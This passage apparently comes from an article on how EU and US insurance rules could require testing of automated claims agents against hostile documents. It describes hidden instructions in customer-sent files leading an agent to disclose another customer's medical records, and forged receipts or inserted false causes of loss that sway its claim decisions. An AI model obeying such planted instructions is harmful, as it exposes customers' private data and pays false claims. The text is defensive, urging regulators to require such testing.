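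Two broader EU laws may fill part of the gap. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers since January 2025, requires most of them to test the computer systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Paying claims is an important function for an insurer, so a serious test of a claims agent ought to include the documents that outsiders can send it. The GDPR also requires regular testing of the measures that keep personal data secure, which matters if a hidden instruction could make an agent disclose another customer's medical records. Both conclusions are inferences from general wording, and the GDPR duty wouldn't cover a forged receipt that only leads to a false payment.

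American regulators could act sooner, because states may add their own questions to the NAIC questionnaire. An examiner could ask how often the insurer's automated claims agent changed its decision when staff inserted a false cause of loss into a genuine file, and whether anyone reading the agent's summary noticed.
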